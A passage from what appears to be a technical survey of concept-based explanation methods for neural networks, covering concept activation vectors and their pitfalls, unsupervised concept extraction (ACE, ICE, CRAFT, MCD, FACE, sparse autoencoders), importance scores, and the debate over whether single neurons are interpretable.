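Here *m* is the number of photographs, τ is the amount by which a photograph's sensitivity typically varies with the choice of examples, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Under their assumptions, each term is the probability that the photograph's true sensitivity is positive. If τ is 0.2 for all four zebras, photograph C counts as 0.58 and the total score is 0.65. If C's sensitivity flips to −0.04, the score falls only to 0.61. The two recommendations are compatible, since averaging several runs makes sense with the original count and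 using a single vector makes sense with the gradual one.

Researchers can also make the vector more stable by dropping the classifier and subtracting the average activation of the counter-examples from the average activation of the concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau found that this *difference of means* gave the least variable vectors for a given amount of computing time. *ConEx* (2026), a method for drawing concept-based heatmaps, computes its vectors the same way. If the vector represents something other than the intended concept, all of these fixes make the results more stable but still wrong.

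### Whether the vector stands for the intended concept

Researchers often judge a concept vector by how accurately its classifier recognises the concept in new pictures. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show that this can be badly misleading. They trained a classifier for "horse" on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without, using activations from ResNet50, a common image classifier. They then ran it on more pictures without horses, collected 50 that it mislabelled as containing horses, and trained a second classifier with these in place of the horse pictures. They did the same for 148 concepts. Although the second classifiers were trained without any examples of their concept, they recognised it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the original classifiers and 50% for guessing.

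The vectors from each pair of classifiers were also similar, with an average *cosine similarity* of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. Some of the wrongly accepted pictures may have contained real parts of the concept, just as cows and horses both have four legs, so this experiment alone doesn't show that the classifiers relied on backgrounds.

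Another test suggests that ordinary classifiers do rely on backgrounds. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the background of each test picture with a random one, these classifiers' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. Pasted pictures look unnatural, which could account for part of the drop, but vectors trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59% on the same pictures. The best method in the comparison used outlines and ignored the object's position, but it reached only 61% on random backgrounds. Difference-of-means vectors reached 54% and did not improve with more examples, because a background that appears in nearly all the examples stays in the average. The most stable vector is therefore not necessarily the one that best represents the concept it is named after.

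Heatmaps showed that the vectors responded to some odd cues. Several vectors for "building" responded to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps to detect sky. But the vectors weren't meaningless, since moving along the "dog" direction raised the scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other labels.

Many different vectors can seem to represent the same concept because a layer may have many thousands of neurons, while a researcher may have only 100 pictures. With so many more dimensions than points, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups. All 148 concepts in the study were perfectly separable in the training pictures. Many boundaries will separate the groups equally well, so the one the classifier learns depends heavily on what else distinguishes those particular pictures.

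The results depend strongly on the probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained vectors for 32 concepts on each of two datasets. The vectors recognised their concepts reasonably well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average similarity below 0.1. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which predicts the model's output from the labelled contents of a picture. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstands, goals and an ice rink with one dataset, and by playthings and roads with the other. They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. This should help, but it can't separate horses from pasture if the training data also shows them together.

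Counter-examples matter as much as examples. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept activation vectors* that the choice of counter-examples is rather arbitrary. In their formulas, the expected difference-of-means vector is the average for the concept minus the average for the counter-examples, so replacing the counter-examples changes the vector even if the concept pictures stay the same. Nicolson and colleagues had this problem with a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer. With random skin images as counter-examples, classifiers for medical signs were only 50–65% accurate. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%, though both versions would have the same name in a report.

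A concept vector can also encode where the concept appears in a picture. Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, an artificial dataset of coloured and textured shapes, to control what determines each label. They trained a network with a label for "striped triangles on the left". Vectors made from stripes on the left scored highly for that label, while vectors made from stripes on the right often scored no differently from random ones. This is useful if the researcher wants to know whether position matters, but misleading if the vector is simply called "striped". They suggest plotting the size of the vector's entries at each position in the picture, which shows whether the entries are larger on one side.

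### Differences between layers

A researcher also has to choose a layer, and the choice can reverse the result. In one test on Elements, the concept "cross" appeared to raise the score for "solid red squares" at one layer and lower it at the next, although classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. In a network trained on ordinary photographs, "striped" appeared to matter for tigers and leopards at a late layer but not at earlier ones.

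To find out how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues gave each concept-label pair a consistency score. The score is 1 if the TCAV scores at all layers fall on the same side of the random baseline and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for the photographs, and the TCAV scores split evenly in 5.5% and 2.1% of cases, respectively. Most results agree across layers, but a researcher who tests only one layer can't tell whether their result does.

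Such conflicts don't necessarily mean that the result from one layer is wrong. Nicolson and colleagues proved that steps along two vectors in different layers can have the same effect on every input only if the computation between the layers has a very unusual form. They suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept. If so, "striped" refers to related but different concepts at early and late layers, and researchers should state which one they tested.

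### Manipulated examples

Someone can also cause these faults deliberately. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, altered the concept pictures without changing the model. They changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so that the pictures' activations moved towards those of unrelated images. Stripes then no longer appeared to matter for recognising zebras. When they moved the activations of corgi pictures towards those of honeycomb textures, corgis appeared important for recognising honeycombs.

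The attack worked even when each test was repeated with 70 sets of random counter-examples, so the usual precaution of averaging many runs gives no protection. Altered pictures designed for one network also misled tests of two others with different architectures, so an attacker may not need access to the model being tested. At some layers, however, the scores for some labels barely changed. Auditors should collect the concept pictures independently, because a company that supplies both the model and the pictures could hide the model's dependence on gender or race without changing the model.

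### Reading a concept and using it

If a classifier can recognise stripes from a layer's activations, the layer contains information about stripes, but the rest of the network may not use it to score a particular label. Suppose that in the two-neuron example the gradient of the zebra score were (3, −4) for every photograph. The sensitivity to "striped" would then be 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. A small change in the "striped" direction would not change the zebra score, even if the classifier recognised stripes perfectly. The layer might contain the information because another label, such as "tiger", depends on it.

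TCAV tries to test whether a network uses a concept, not just whether the concept can be read from its activations, by measuring the concept's effect on the output. This works only if the concept's vector represents nothing else. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of the Elements dataset in which only triangles could be red. For the label "striped triangles", TCAV correctly gave high scores to "striped" and "triangle", but it also gave a high score to "red". Colour had no bearing on the correct label, and the network correctly identified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it probably did not use redness. Perfect accuracy doesn't quite prove this, because redness could have raised the network's output for the label without changing any predictions. The vector for "red" also partly represented "triangle", because the two went together in training. In a version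 where colours and shapes varied independently, the high score for "red" disappeared.

Ramaswamy and colleagues give another reason to doubt that a readable concept is a step in the model's reasoning. They measured how easily a linear classifier could learn each concept and found that the concepts were often harder to learn than the labels they were supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" relied on toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to recognise than bathrooms. The measurements used activations from a different network from the one being explained, and a model could still combine several weak cues into a confident answer. But a network doesn't have to detect a bathtub before it classifies a room as a bathroom, unless its designers trained it to predict labelled concepts first.

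## Extracting concepts without labels

Extraction methods search a network's activations for patterns that recur across many inputs. A person then looks at examples of each pattern to decide what it might represent. This requires no labelled examples or list of concepts chosen in advance. A researcher testing from such a list would probably have missed the ski pants in the astronaut photograph. However, the search doesn't take meaning into account, so it may find patterns that no one would recognise.

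### One equation with different constraints

To set up the search, a researcher runs *n* inputs through the network up to a chosen layer and stacks their activations as the rows of a matrix *A*. The aim is to approximate *A* with the product of two smaller matrices:

$$A \approx ZD$$

Each of the *k* rows of the dictionary *D* is a direction in activation space and a candidate concept. Each row of *Z* gives the amount of each direction needed to rebuild one input's activation. With 1,000 photographs, 2,048 neurons and 25 concepts, *A* holds about two million numbers, while *Z* and *D* together hold about 76,000. The method therefore has to find patterns that many photographs share.

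Suppose a two-neuron layer represents stripes with the direction (0.8, 0.6) and grass with (0, 1). If a photograph produces the activation (4, 5), that activation contains 5 units of stripes and 2 of grass, because 5 × (0.8, 0.6) + 2 × (0, 1) = (4, 5).

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that four common methods all try to make the squared difference between *A* and *ZD* as small as possible. According to Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, such methods "only differ in their constraints". For the activation (4, 5), the results might look like this:

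| Method | Constraint | How it might rebuild (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | Each row of *Z* contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros | The nearest cluster centre, say (4, 3) |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The directions are perpendicular and have length 1 | 6.2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1.6 × (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | *Z* and *D* contain no negative numbers | 5 × (0.8, 0.6) + 2 × (0, 1) |
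| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes *Z*, with few non-zero entries per row | 6.4 × (0.62, 0.78), a separate direction for striped animals on grass |

K-means allows each activation only one concept, so it leaves out the grass. PCA gives the smallest possible error for a given number of directions, but its second direction here subtracts from the first neuron, and a negative amount of a concept is hard to interpret. PCA also picks directions along which the activations vary, so it can miss a concept that is present in every picture. Fel, Boutin and colleagues give the example of a dog's head in pictures of dogs. NMF can only add concepts together, so it tends to break pictures into parts.

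Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared three of the methods on ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With the ResNet50 classifier, PCA had a relative reconstruction error of 0.54 and used every direction for every picture. NMF had a slightly higher error of 0.57, and 44% of the entries in its *Z* were zero. K-means had an error of 0.66, and 95% of its entries were zero. NMF is slightly less accurate than PCA but gives much shorter descriptions, which helps to explain why several of the image methods use it.

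When the amounts in *Z* cannot be negative, the activations that a dictionary can build form a cone, which contains all non-negative mixtures of the dictionary's directions. Rocchi and colleagues use this cone to compare extracted concepts with labelled ones. If a concept vector learned from labelled examples lies inside the cone, the dictionary can rebuild it.

### Clustering pieces of pictures

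*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which removed TCAV's need for labelled examples. In the paper's experiments, ACE took 50 photographs of one class and cut each three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the pieces ranged from patches of texture to whole objects. It resized each piece to fit the network's input, padded it with grey and recorded its activation. K-means sorted the activations into 25 clusters. ACE then kept the 40 pieces nearest each cluster's centre and dropped clusters that were too small or came from too few photographs. TCAV used the remaining clusters as concept examples and scored their importance.

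ACE ranked the players' jerseys, not the ball, as the most important concept for "basketball". Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 of the training photographs and found jerseys in 48. A researcher choosing concepts in advance might well have tested only the ball.

In ACE, the network receives distorted image pieces with grey borders, which can affect the activations. ACE also discards many pieces and provides no way to get from the clusters back to a prediction. A researcher could therefore find ten important concepts without knowing whether they account for most of the model's behaviour or very little of it.

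### Measuring what the concepts leave out

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, addressed this with a *completeness* score, which measures how much of the model's accuracy one can recover from the concepts alone:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{best accuracy from the concepts} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

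To find the best accuracy, they train a small network to turn the concept scores back into an activation, then pass this activation through the model's remaining layers. Suppose the model's accuracy is 90%, guessing would give 2%, and the concepts alone give 79%. Completeness is then (79 − 2)/(90 − 2) = 0.875.

A set of concepts can be missing only one of the concepts a model uses and still have a completeness of zero. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that answers "yes" when an odd number of concepts is present, where each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. Predicting the model's answer from all but one of the concepts is no better than guessing.

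Their method, often called ConceptSHAP after its importance score, chooses directions that make completeness high. Two other terms in the objective keep the concepts readable: one pulls each direction towards its nearest image patches, and the other pushes different directions apart. On a dataset of 50 kinds of animals, the method started with 70 directions, and 53 were left after the researchers removed near-duplicates. All the classes shared these directions, so one grass concept could matter for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. On a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97.

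High completeness does not prove that the model uses the concepts, because the small network that rebuilds the activations learns its own way of combining them. The model may combine them differently or ignore some. The formula also measures how often predictions from the rebuilt activations are correct, rather than how often they match the model's original predictions. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs, and those inputs would be the ones a developer most wants explained.

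### Factorising the activations

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE, which fixed ACE's one-way procedure more directly. A convolutional network produces a separate list of numbers for each position in a picture, and ICE uses these lists as the rows of *A* instead of cutting up the pictures. Multiplying *Z* by *D* gives back an approximate activation, which the researcher can feed through the rest of the network to see how much the prediction changes.

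Zhang and colleagues tried k-means, PCA and NMF. Predictions from PCA's reconstructions were closest to the originals, with NMF not far behind, but people found the NMF concepts easier to identify. (Rocchi and colleagues list ICE as a method with perpendicular directions, which fits only the PCA version.)

ICE works best at the last layer before the network averages over positions and multiplies by a fixed list of weights, *w*. There, the score for a label splits exactly into a sum:

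$$\text{score} = \sum_i \bar z_i\,(D_i \cdot w) + \text{remainder} + \text{constant}$$

Here *z̄<sub>i</sub>* is the average presence of concept *i* across the picture, and *D<sub>i</sub>* · *w* is its importance. In the zebra example, stripes contributed 1 point and grassland 6. If the network's actual score were 7.5 and the constant were zero, the remainder would be 0.5, the contribution of everything the concepts did not rebuild. At earlier layers, the importance varies from picture to picture, so ICE can only give an average.

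Fel, Picard and colleagues object that ICE's concepts depend on position in the image, so grass at the top and grass at the bottom count as different concepts. But ICE uses the same directions at every position, so this should happen only if the network's activations for grass vary with its position.

Fel, Picard and colleagues designed CRAFT to combine ACE's use of image pieces with ICE's factorisation. CRAFT takes rectangular crops, which need no grey padding and resemble the crops that many networks see in training. It averages each crop's activation over all positions, then applies NMF to the averages. The researchers also select photographs by the label the model gave them, right or wrong, because using only correctly labelled photographs would leave out the model's mistakes.

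CRAFT's main fix is for concepts that mix several things together. These can appear in late layers, because a classifier has to separate its classes by the last layer and tends to merge the different things that belong to one class along the way. When this happens, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises their activations from an earlier layer. This splits the concept into sub-concepts, and the researcher can repeat the step. CRAFT can also trace a concept back to the pixels, which gives a heatmap for each concept instead of one for the whole prediction.

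Crops do not follow the outlines of objects, so a crop of a chain saw's blade will usually include some of the log. CRAFT also has no equivalent of ICE's exact sum, so a reader sees which concepts matter most but not how much of the score they leave unexplained.

### Using subspaces instead of directions

All of these methods represent a concept as a single direction or cluster centre. But a network may need several directions to represent a concept such as grass, which can be long or short, green or yellow. A method limited to single directions would have to list those directions as separate concepts.

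Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, let a concept be a subspace, such as a plane, with as many dimensions as the data seem to need. MCD looks for activations that it can rebuild from a few of the others, which suggests that they lie in the same subspace, and groups them. It then uses PCA within each group to find a set of directions that span the subspace. Whatever lies outside all the subspaces goes into a leftover part, so the pieces always add up to the full activation. If no subspace overlaps with what the others span, there is only one way to make the split:

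$$h = h^{(1)} + h^{(2)} + \dots + h^{(k)} + h^{\text{rest}}$$

At the last layer, multiplying each piece by the weights *w* gives its contribution to the label's score, which is the sum of these contributions and a constant. Vielhaben and colleagues report that MCD needs far fewer concepts than single-direction methods to reach a given level of completeness. They measure completeness by how much of the model's own prediction the concepts cover. Yeh and colleagues define it differently, so the two scores are not comparable.

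A concept represented by a subspace is harder to interpret than one represented by a single direction, where doubling the amount of the concept always doubles its contribution to the score. In a plane, two photographs can contain equal amounts of "grass" but get opposite contributions from it. For example, if the weights within the plane are (1, −1), the components (3, 0) and (0, 3) have the same length but contribute 3 and −3. A reader who sees only the concept's name and amount couldn't tell why. Also, the contributions add up exactly to the score only if every step after the layer is linear.

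MCD's regions are also blocky, because each position in the network's grid covers a square patch that may cross the edge of an object. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues tried to fix this with HU-MCD. It returns to cutting pictures into segments, but does so with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained to outline objects. To avoid ACE's grey padding, HU-MCD passes a mask through the network alongside the picture, so that each layer after the first ignores the area outside the segment. It then groups the segments into subspaces as MCD does. In photographs of tailed frogs, HU-MCD found a concept consisting of human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs.

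People found HU-MCD's concepts considerably easier to recognise than those of ACE or MCD. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute this to the segmentation model, which was trained on human-drawn outlines. But this training also makes the candidate concepts less independent of human expectations. If a network relies on a faint texture that crosses several objects, a method that starts from object outlines is unlikely to find it. The masking technique was designed for convolutional networks, and the experiments covered only ten classes.

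### Tying the concepts to the predictions

ICE and CRAFT choose the directions that best reconstruct the activations, whether or not those directions affect the output. *FACE* reports that a network's accuracy on a set of train photographs fell from 100% to 40% when CRAFT's reconstructed activations replaced the originals.

FACE adds a second term to NMF, which penalises any change in the model's predictions:

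$$\min_{Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - ZD \rVert^2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(A)\,\|\,f(ZD)\big)$$

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and larger the more they differ. Suppose the network's probabilities for "zebra" and "horse" are 0.9 and 0.1 before reconstruction, and 0.6 and 0.4 after it. The predicted label is still "zebra", but the divergence is about 0.23, so FACE counts this as an error. λ sets how much the predictions matter compared with the activations.

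This may seem to conflict with a result from Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*. They proved that a small reconstruction error does limit the error in the output:

$$\text{output error} \le L \times \text{reconstruction error}$$

*L* is the largest factor by which the later layers can magnify a change in the activation. If *L* is 2, a reconstruction error of 0.1 can shift the output by at most 0.2, but if *L* is 50, it can shift it by up to 5. Both claims are therefore correct, since a perfect reconstruction guarantees the original output, but a good, imperfect one guarantees little unless *L* is small. In the same work, Kůr and colleagues also explain why ICE's sum is exact at the last layer. When everything after the concepts is linear, removing a concept, adding it alone and multiplying its amount by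 its gradient all give the same contribution.

FACE rebuilds the activations less accurately than ICE, with a squared error of 0.497 compared with 0.296 on ImageNet using the ResNet-34 network. It also needs tuning. The researchers used a λ of 10⁻⁵ for ImageNet and 10⁵ for a set of celebrity faces, and large values made the ImageNet results worse. They didn't test whether people understand the concepts. People might not, because a factorisation could lower the penalty by learning a direction that carries the label's score but corresponds to nothing recognisable in the picture.

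### Sparse autoencoders

Most of the image methods look for a few dozen concepts, often in one class at a time. A language model covers so many subjects that its dictionary may need thousands or millions of directions, far more than the layer has neurons. With that many directions, there are infinitely many ways to rebuild any activation exactly, so a method has to favour the ways that use only a few directions.

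An SAE does this in two steps. The *encoder* computes how much of each feature is present, and the *decoder* adds up the features' directions in those amounts:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b), \qquad \hat h = D^{\top} z + c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* are all learned, by adjusting them over many activations to reduce a loss with two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

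The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the amount of each feature, so a feature stays at zero unless it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. Training also has to limit the length of the directions in *D*. Otherwise, it could reduce the penalty by shrinking the amounts and lengthening the directions, without using fewer features.

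The penalty also makes the SAE understate how much of a feature is present, even when it finds the right feature. Suppose an activation lies exactly 5 units along one feature's direction, which has length 1, and λ is 1. The loss is then (5 − *z*)² + *z*, which is smallest at *z* = 4.5 instead of 5.

The *top-k* variant removes the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest amounts. If the encoder's results before ReLU are 5, 2, 0.3 and −1, the ordinary version keeps the first three, whereas top-k with *k* = 2 keeps only 5 and 2. The researcher sets the number of active features directly, and no penalty shrinks the amounts. But a simple input gets the same number of features as a complicated one. BatchTopK instead sets the limit for a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others.

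An SAE is also fast to apply. For each new photograph, CRAFT has to solve a small optimisation problem to find how much of each concept is present, but an SAE's encoder computes this in one step. This speed matters when the data run to billions of words.

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. Some responded to DNA sequences, others to legal language, Hebrew text or nutrition statements. Researchers disagree about whether single neurons could do the same. In 2024, Anthropic trained a dictionary of about 34 million features on a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained a top-k dictionary of 16 million on GPT-4. These were the largest dictionaries publicly described at the time. About 65% of the features in Anthropic's largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens (the words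 and word fragments that a language model reads), so a dictionary can have far fewer usable concepts than features.

Some features in the 2023 dictionary were oddly specific. Hundreds were for the word "the", including separate ones for physics and mathematics. These distinctions may exist because they help the model predict the words that follow. After "the" in a materials science paper, for example, words such as "magnetic" and "coupling" are more likely than usual. A person who looked only at the inputs would not see this purpose.

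### Scoring the importance of each concept

After a method extracts concepts, researchers still need to know how much each one matters. TCAV measures the effect of a small step along one direction, so it can miss concepts that matter only in combination. Two other scores account for combinations.

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Yeh and colleagues use them to divide up the completeness score. One adds the concepts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much completeness rises when concept *i* joins. With *m* concepts in a set *C*:

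$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m - |S| - 1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\big]$$

Suppose completeness is 0.6 with stripes alone, 0.5 with grass alone and 0.8 with both. Stripes add 0.6 if they come first and 0.3 if they come second, so their score is the average, 0.45. Grass adds 0.5 or 0.2, so its score is 0.35, and the two scores add up to 0.8. Averaging over orders is the only scoring rule with all four properties that Yeh and colleagues require: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable concepts get equal scores, a concept that never helps gets zero, and a weighted sum of two completeness measures gives the same weighted sum of scores. The 53 animal concepts have about 9 × 10¹⁵ subsets, so in practice one has to estimate the scores from a sample of them.

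A concept can have a higher Shapley value than another but a weaker effect on individual outputs. In the film reviews, a concept covering harsh words such as "worst" and "awful" scored 0.280, while one covering milder negatives such as "not" and "even" scored 0.306. But when Yeh and colleagues added harsh phrases to the reviews, the average prediction fell from 0.516 to 0.103, while the milder phrases lowered it only to 0.364. They suggest that the milder concept helps with weakly negative reviews that the harsh one misses. The scores of all four concepts should add up to the completeness of 0.97, but the published values add up to only 0.90, so small differences between them may not be reliable.

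*Sobol indices* measure how much the output varies when a concept varies. Fel, Picard and colleagues multiply each concept's presence by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the activation and record the output *Y*. The total Sobol index of concept *i* is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \text{all multipliers except that of } i)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

To compute the numerator, one varies the multiplier for concept *i* while holding the others fixed, measures how much the output changes, and averages the result over many settings of the others. In the zebra example, stripes contribute up to 1 point and grassland up to 6. Variance depends on the squares of these numbers, so the indices are 1/37 and 36/37, or about 0.03 and 0.97. Grassland contributes 86% of the score but has an index of 0.97, so Sobol indices are not shares of the score.

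The indices also have no sign. If grassland lowered the zebra score by 6 points instead of raising it, its index would be the same. An auditor who wants to know whether "female" raises or lowers a score would need to check the direction separately. The indices can also add up to more than 1, because each interaction counts in full toward the index of every concept involved. If the output is the product of two multipliers, for example, each concept has an index of 4/7, and the two add up to 8/7.

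### Choosing the settings

The results depend on several settings that no formula decides, but the examples for each concept often show when a setting is wrong.

The choice of layer affects which kinds of concept a method can find. Examples of a concept from an early layer tend to share a colour or an edge but no recognisable object. Examples from a late layer may have no visible feature in common, only their class, and CRAFT's sub-concepts are meant to separate these mixed groups. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers of their network and chose a fairly late one as a compromise between textures and objects. Zhang and colleagues used the last suitable layer because the importance scores are exact there.

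With too few concepts, the reconstruction error stays high and the examples for one concept fall into two or more unrelated groups. In FACE's experiments, results improved sharply between 5 and 25 concepts and then levelled off. Instead of a fixed number, Grobrügge and colleagues use the average number of segments per picture. With too many concepts, near-duplicates appear. For example, ACE produced separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea, all with similar importance. Duplicates aren't always a mistake, since the network may treat the three surfaces differently. One could check this by testing whether the three concepts affect the same labels. In an SAE, a large share of features that never become active also suggests that the dictionary is too big for the data or that training went badly.

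The way a method divides images can create artifacts in the concepts it finds. If ACE's examples share an outline or a wide grey border but show different things, the cluster probably reflects the padding. If a method uses crops and every example contains both an object and its usual surroundings, it is unclear which one the concept represents. Smaller crops might separate them. In methods that use the network's own grid, highlighted regions that cut across objects suggest that the grid is too coarse for the concept.

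Finally, a dictionary can cover one class or all of them. Separate dictionaries are easier to fit, but the same grass concept may appear in the dictionaries for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats with slightly different directions, and a developer may not notice that all three classes depend on it. A shared dictionary makes this obvious but can represent rare classes poorly. Yeh and colleagues also calculate completeness for each class, which would reveal a dictionary that does well on average but explains almost nothing about one class.

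## Choosing between single neurons and learned directions

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, so researchers have to train it, choose its size and check that its features belong to the original model. Single neurons are already part of the model and need none of this. Researchers turned to learned directions anyway because most neurons, especially in language models, seemed impossible to interpret. In 2026, several groups argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than people had thought.

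### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the early image classifier InceptionV1, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even less interpretable in two 2023 results that Cammarata (2026) recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

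The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts. Suppose the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, 72° apart, and a concept counts as present if the activation lies more than 0.5 units along its direction:

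| Direction | Position when only "dog" is present | Position when "dog" and "bread" are present |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Wheel | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Bread | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Violin | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Snow | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When the input contains only a dog, only the dog direction passes 0.5. When it contains a dog and bread, neither of their directions passes, and the network detects a wheel that isn't there. Such errors matter less when concepts rarely coincide. If each concept independently appears in half of all inputs, two or more coincide in 81% of inputs, compared with about 0.1% if each appears in 1% of inputs. Overlapping therefore causes few errors when concepts are rare, as most subjects are in a large collection of text. Anthropic researchers trained a tiny network to store 400 concepts with only 30 neurons, and it overlapped them when they were rare.

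Superposition would make neurons look polysemantic even though each direction stands for one concept. The first neuron in the example measures horizontal position, so it is positive for dogs, wheels and snow. That grouping is arbitrary, because the network could have worked just as well with the concepts in another order around the circle. Before studying anything else, a researcher would have to recover the five directions, which is what SAEs try to do. The tiny network shows that superposition can happen, but not that it explains the confusing neurons in large models.

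### The case that researchers misread the evidence

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that networks mostly don't use superposition, which means storing several concepts in the same neurons. The original example of superposition came from a *circuit*, a set of connected neurons that work together, which Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. In it, a car detector seemed to spread its output into several neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron recovers it, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

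Almost all the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed to be arbitrary mixtures of concepts. Cammarata blames the model's architecture and the weak tools of the time. When the model was retrained at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons of smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger networks had separate neurons for many kinds of car. Superposition predicts instead that smaller networks will combine more unrelated concepts. This is the best evidence in the essay because it varies network size, which superposition is supposed to depend on. However, it comes from one family of image classifiers and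 relies on a judgement about which neurons are easy to interpret.

For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Neurons in many recent models can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts each side, or *pole*, separately. In early audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing.

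Cammarata attributes much of what still looks polysemantic to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts responding to related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Other neurons look polysemantic because of the tool used to study them. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool examined only the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat".

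A researcher could excuse almost any mixture of meanings in a neuron by calling some of them offshoots of others, just as the label "snow or white fur" could make a mixed direction look like a single concept. Tracking the neuron during training helps prevent this, because the researcher can see whether one meaning led to the next. But a person reading an explanation sees only the trained neuron, and may find "iy" and "do it yourself" as confusing as two unrelated concepts.

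### How many neurons a behaviour needs

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. Every layer adds its result to a running total called the *residual stream*. The neurons in this debate are inside the MLP layers. In many recent models, each one computes two numbers from the residual stream *x*, multiplies them to get its activation *a*, and adds a fixed vector *w* in that amount:

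$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{contribution} = a\,w$$

SiLU maps strongly negative numbers to nearly zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can be negative, in which case the neuron adds a negative multiple of *w*.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how many of these neurons one needs to account for a behaviour. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs, but they had used the MLP layer's output, where the contributions of all its neurons are already mixed together. Arora and colleagues used the activations *a* instead. They gave the model Llama 3.1 8B beginnings such as "The parents" and measured how much more strongly it favoured "are" over "is". They then kept the units that contributed most, set the rest to their average activations,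 and calculated how much of this preference, *m*, survived:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{everything averaged})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{everything averaged})}$$

If the preference is 6 in the full model, 1 with everything averaged and 5.5 with the circuit, the circuit's share of the preference is (5.5 − 1)/(6 − 1), or 0.9. Using activations instead of outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Better estimates of each unit's contribution closed the remaining gap with SAEs. About 200 neurons kept nearly all of the preference, and averaging out only those neurons removed nearly all of it.

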